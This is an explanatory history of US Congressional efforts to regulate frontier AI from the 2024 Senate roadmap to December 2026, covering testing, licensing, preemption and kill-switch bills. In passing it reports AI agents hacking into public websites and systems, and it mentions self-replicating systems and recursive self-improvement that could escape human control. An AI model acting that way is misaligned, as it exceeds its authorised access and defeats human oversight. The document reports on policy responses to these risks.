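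The senators came closest to mandatory testing when they asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring a model to be evaluated before it is deployed. Congress would still have to pass any such requirement. The senators did not specify who would carry out the evaluation, what result would count as a failure or whether anyone could stop a release.

The senators preferred a threshold based on capabilities, meaning what a system can do. Some forum participants had proposed regulating models above a certain size or amount of training computation, and others had proposed classifying AI by its use. Focusing on capabilities makes sense for general-purpose models, because the same model may write code, give medical advice and help with a cyberattack. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the senators suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" where tests were inadequate,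 but they didn't propose a number.

The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, had led the 2023 call for a pause, set out a more developed version in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). A model would be regulated if it met any one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations of training computation, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), two trillion tokens (small pieces of text) of training data, or a set score on a test of capability or risk. The developer would then need an independent audit and a licence to distribute the model. A company could not avoid regulation by keeping just one number low, but the rule would also cover some harmless models.

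In the national security chapter, the senators noted that AGI had no widely agreed definition and that there was no agreed threshold for when a system had reached it. They asked committees to work with experts on a better definition, assess AGI's likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop a policy framework. That order could delay regulation for years, though it would be reasonable for a research project. The institute objected that risk increases with capability rather than beginning at a fixed line called AGI, so Congress could regulate the most advanced systems before anyone agreed on a definition.

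In its most drastic proposal, the roadmap asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear weapons information. It also asked them to consider when, "or if", to put export controls on powerful systems. Both ideas treat a frontier model as a potential weapon, but neither would help much if the American developer lost control of the model.

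### What became of the requests from the eighth forum

Proposals for public funding of testing fared best in the roadmap. Bourgon had suggested more funding for NIST to study dangerous capabilities and a larger budget for the Commerce Department to enforce export controls on chips. The roadmap's funding priorities include both, though this doesn't show that he persuaded the senators, since neither idea was unusual in Washington. Bengio had also warned against making the government responsible for finding safety problems in the most capable models, because he thought companies would invest much more in safety if they had to prove their models were safe.

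The senators greatly weakened that burden of proof, which Russell had also requested. A company could evaluate a model before deployment, get alarming results and release it anyway, unless the law made release depend on the results. Bengio had wanted proof of safety before full training as well as before deployment, but the senators' wording covers only deployment. He had also argued that a regulator, not a chief executive, should decide whether to make a powerful frontier model open-source. The senators asked committees to investigate the policy implications of open and closed releases.

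Russell's red lines included a ban on systems that divulge classified information, with immediate removal from the market for any that did. In the roadmap, the senators encouraged defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with developers to prevent models from leaking such information, but they did not include the penalty. They also left out his red lines against systems that copy themselves or break into other computers.

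The roadmap also leaves out Bourgon's licensing office and chip registry, and the off-switch that Bengio wanted a regulator to control. The senators asked committees to look into security mechanisms built into advanced chips, but did not propose giving anyone the power to halt a model's development. Even the voluntary measures were weaker than one already in use. Kaplan had told the forum that Anthropic's own policy required it to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind, and the roadmap has no such condition.

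Omaar, who had doubted the alarm, got more of what she asked for. The senators also wanted an agreed definition of AGI, though they did not adopt her early-warning body. More surprisingly, they did not name alignment research among their recommendations, although Schumer had said at the end of the forum that everyone could agree on its importance. They asked instead for legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities, which could include alignment research but would not have to.

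### The reception

Industry was pleased with the roadmap. IBM's Arvind Krishna, whose company was helping to lead the campaign against strict safety rules, promised to "help bring this roadmap to life" (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad to find no "AI scaremongering" and no proposal for a single federal AI agency. The Software Alliance welcomed the focus on innovation and the call for a privacy law.

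Most civil society groups thought the senators had offered industry money while postponing protections for everyone else. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who took part in the first forum, told Roll Call that the plan was "scant on details", especially on guardrails. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, including twice in the appendix. *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that Venkatasubramanian felt "betrayed" after joining the discussions in good faith. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the forums "a stalling tactic".

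The contrast between money and protection is fair, because the senators gave the spending proposal an amount, a target schedule and a legislative method, but did not give all three to any of the protections. The spending was also only a recommendation, though, and Congress did not provide the money.

Kak and West also wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them, essentially what Bengio and Russell had asked for. Critics in POLITICO's October 2023 report had feared that attention to distant dangers would crowd out rules on present ones. But in May 2024, people worried about discrimination and those worried about extinction were asking for a similar rule, which the roadmap did not include.

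A few reactions did not fit this division. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) praised the senators for recognising the risks of AGI but called for faster action. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, thought the senators had gone too far with provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He objected in particular to new export controls and the possibility of classifying AI like nuclear secrets.

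The senators' main defence was that committees should write the laws. Schumer said the roadmap was meant to "supplement, not supplant" their work, and that the group had always known it would have to go to them "to get the specifics done". This was consistent with his promise in June 2023. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist who had briefed the group, also doubted that it could have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

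The four senators had formed the group partly because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, but the roadmap returned the subject to several committees. Deferring to committees did not prevent the four from introducing their own bill, as any senator can. The Future of Life Institute feared that the extra round of deliberation would delay regulation until it was too late to be effective.

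Schumer also said that regulation was very hard because AI was "changing too quickly" and that the group had not wanted to rush. A year earlier, he had cited that speed as a reason for holding the forums. Lazzaro replied that proposing rules after a year of work would hardly have been rushing, especially when the senators wanted billions of dollars as soon as possible. Rapid change is a good reason to avoid writing a fixed computing threshold into law, but a weaker reason not to decide who should have the power to set and update one.

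Schumer told reporters that individual AI bills should go forward as they became ready and that those on elections were the top priority, Axios reported. He did not plan a single large AI bill.

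## What became of the bills on frontier AI?

By early December 2026, two and a half years after the roadmap returned the subject to committees, Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks or to prevent catastrophic harm. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Only some would have placed duties on the developers of the most capable models.

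### Licences and voluntary standards, 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley started with one of the strictest proposals. Their framework of September 2023 would have created an independent body to license and audit companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It would also have let people harmed by AI sue these companies. But the framework was only an outline, so committees had no text to amend or approve, and the roadmap did not take up licensing.

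In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Democratic control, approved two weaker bills. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the AI Safety Institute into law and had it develop voluntary standards. The Biden administration had created the institute without legislation, so a later president could have closed it. Young was among the bill's Republican sponsors, but Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, said it would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute", according to MeriTalk. The other bill came from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It mostly concerned transparency and standards for AI in consequential uses such as critical infrastructure, and would have affected frontier models only indirectly.

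Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, without a vote of the full Senate. Schumer has accused Republicans of walking away from talks. Cruz's attack on the institute fits this charge, but Republican sponsorship of the two bills does not. Schumer also controlled the Senate's schedule at the time and could have tried to bring either bill to the floor. But he would probably have needed 60 votes, as with most Senate legislation, and weeks of floor time in an election year.

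### The attempt to halt state laws, 2025

Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House from January 2025, and Cruz took over the Commerce Committee. The main dispute became preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. That year the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with a national rule, but the moratorium came with no federal safety standard.

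Cruz rewrote the moratorium for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, so the moratorium could have passed without Democratic votes. But Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise with Cruz, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. POLITICO reported that Cruz would revive the idea. That autumn House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, but this attempt also failed. Fox News had reported that the Senate was "quietly winning the battle" over the states' powers.

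President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of losing funds could discourage states from passing them. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect. The co-sponsors listed by Capitol Releases were all Democrats.

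The 99–1 vote is good evidence that senators would not give up state laws for nothing. It does not show how strict a federal standard they would want in exchange, and that question became the central problem in 2026.

Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal had replaced their licensing outline with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. According to PYMNTS (2025), the bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. Developers would have to take part before deploying their most advanced systems or face fines of at least $1 million a day. "It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly," Hawley said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. It was modest compared with licensing,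 because the programme's main purpose was to inform later regulation. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte, who had opposed licences two years earlier, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The text published by Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had sections on transparency for frontier models, audits by independent organisations and protection for whistleblowers. The broad proposal also covered workforce training and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

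In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still regulate how people used or deployed models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The office also expected it to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

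One national rule is simpler for an AI company than several state rules, but the exchange is worthwhile for a state only if the federal rule is strict enough. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Unlike a federal floor, a ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules even if the federal rule proved inadequate. The three-year limit makes this less serious, but three years is a long time in AI development.

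The draft immediately divided Democrats. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Lieu and two colleagues, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the preemption. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) also reported trouble for the draft among Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favoured preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, rather than to Obernolte, for AI legislation.

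Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework that addresses whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", and it would keep the three-year preemption. Trahan said it would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, instead of inside the national security agencies. By mid-September, the bill was the most comprehensive safety bill before Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing, but no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

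### The Senate talks of September 2026

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products. For a few days the Senate seemed likely to respond. Klobuchar, Thune (by then majority leader) and Cruz were working on a bill building on the 2024 one. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week.

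The negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This went much further than the roadmap, which had left open whether anyone could stop a release. A duty of care mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong, when a court or regulator decides whether the company took reasonable steps. It might encourage caution beforehand, but it would be little use if a model caused a disaster beyond any company's ability to pay. A power to block releases can prevent the harm if the regulator has good tests and is willing to use the power.

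The draft would also override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not one of the negotiators but raised concerns publicly on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, though she did not reject it outright, and she wanted independent testing. The disagreement was about what the states should get in exchange for their laws. Whether a duty of care would satisfy either side depended on who enforced it and what counted as reasonable.

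On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee would not act before the November election, which left only the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

Other members tried narrower or more drastic bills.

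| Sponsor | What the bill would do | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Test advanced AI at the Department of Energy | In committee for a year; sponsors pressed for a vote |
| Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Introduced in the House in July |
| John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican | Require a kill switch controlled by companies, not the government | Sponsor planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September |
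| Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat | Create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release | Blocked by a Republican objection |
| Bernie Sanders | Permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September |

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. They asked for a vote but did not get one before the election. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described the most far-reaching proposal, which would create a Cabinet department to police the industry.

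Kennedy's choice of unanimous consent reflected how little time remained. The procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can stop it by objecting. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Kennedy considered a larger AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session as well. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported the objection to Warner's bill and his promise to keep pushing it. The objection shows that at least one senator opposed the bill, or opposed passing it that way, but not how a full vote would have gone.

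### Why the bills stalled

Conflict between the parties explains less about what became of these bills than one might expect. Most had sponsors from both parties, and some of the sharpest disputes were within a party. Among Democrats, Lieu and Trahan disagreed over Lieu's proposed commission. Among Republicans, Scalise deferred to Guthrie over Obernolte, and Cruz opposed Hawley's call for federal testing. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but wanted industry to lead on regulation. The clearest conflict between the parties was over the AI Safety Institute in 2024, though the bill on the institute also had Republican sponsors.

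Preemption best explains why the two most ambitious efforts, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks, ran into trouble. Many Republicans would not accept a federal standard that left state laws in force, and many Democrats would not give up those laws for a weak federal standard. But Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme spent a year in committee even though it did not depend on a deal over state laws.

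Committee jurisdiction helps to explain that delay. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the planned Senate bill both depended on one committee, Commerce, whose chairman could decide what it considered. Senators often complain that AI falls under too many committees, but the power of a single chairman was a bigger obstacle. Leaders had similar power in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that there would be no action on AI before a six-week recess.

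Opposition from the White House made it easier for Republican leaders to wait. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day Johnson said that companies "can self-regulate". Even without a formal veto threat, few members want to spend months on a bill that the president will reject. But White House opposition cannot explain the whole period, because the Senate negotiators were already divided before Trump's post, and the bills of 2024 failed under a president who supported the AI Safety Institute.

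The effect of lobbying is the hardest to judge. Industry had spent record sums on AI lobbying, and Johnson's case for self-regulation was close to what many companies wanted. By September 2026, however, some of the most urgent warnings came from people inside the leading laboratories. There is no public record of a particular bill failing because a company asked for that, though lobbying may have kept strict bills from being written.

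Bills on deepfakes and children are a useful comparison with the frontier AI bills because they went through the same Congress and involved many of the same people. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, unanimously approved his bill with Schatz on children's use of chatbots, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

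These bills addressed harm to identifiable victims, so Congress did not have to judge a future danger, which probably improved their chances. Even so, Klobuchar's bill against deceptive AI content in elections had not advanced past introduction by August 2026. On 30 September Cruz, a powerful chairman, blocked a bill by Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relayed POLITICO's reporting.

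The failure also had causes unrelated to AI. Solender noted that Congress had not regularly passed large bipartisan laws for decades, and that the exceptions usually came during crises. The September warnings came weeks before an election, when even a crisis might not have been enough to get a law passed.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, and AI became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer on 12 November. A week later John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly". In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress, including independent evaluation of models and rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive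 self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more capable ones.

He proposed a select committee on AI to complement the existing committees. Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called in September for a bipartisan one. By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

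Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee. His plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), also included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could escape human control. He wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. A joint committee could settle differences between the chambers earlier, but Congress would still have to decide whether the committee could send bills to the floor. Without that power, it would be similar to the Insight Forums, but with a permanent staff.

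Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers. In 2024, by contrast, he had not planned a single large AI bill. Senate Democrats reelected him as leader over Van Hollen in a secret ballot on 1 December, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reported that the two said afterwards they were ready to work together.

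House Democrats were also preparing to write their own plan instead of relying on the FRONTIER Act. Lieu had promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year and privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House. On 4 December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party now argued that rapid AI development required action.

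Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will choose which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which should help proposals for independent testing. But Hickenlooper expected at most 56 Democratic seats, so most bills will still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. Hawley may be the easiest Republican to win over, since his bill with Blumenthal already calls for federal testing. Democrats may get the other votes only in exchange for preemption.
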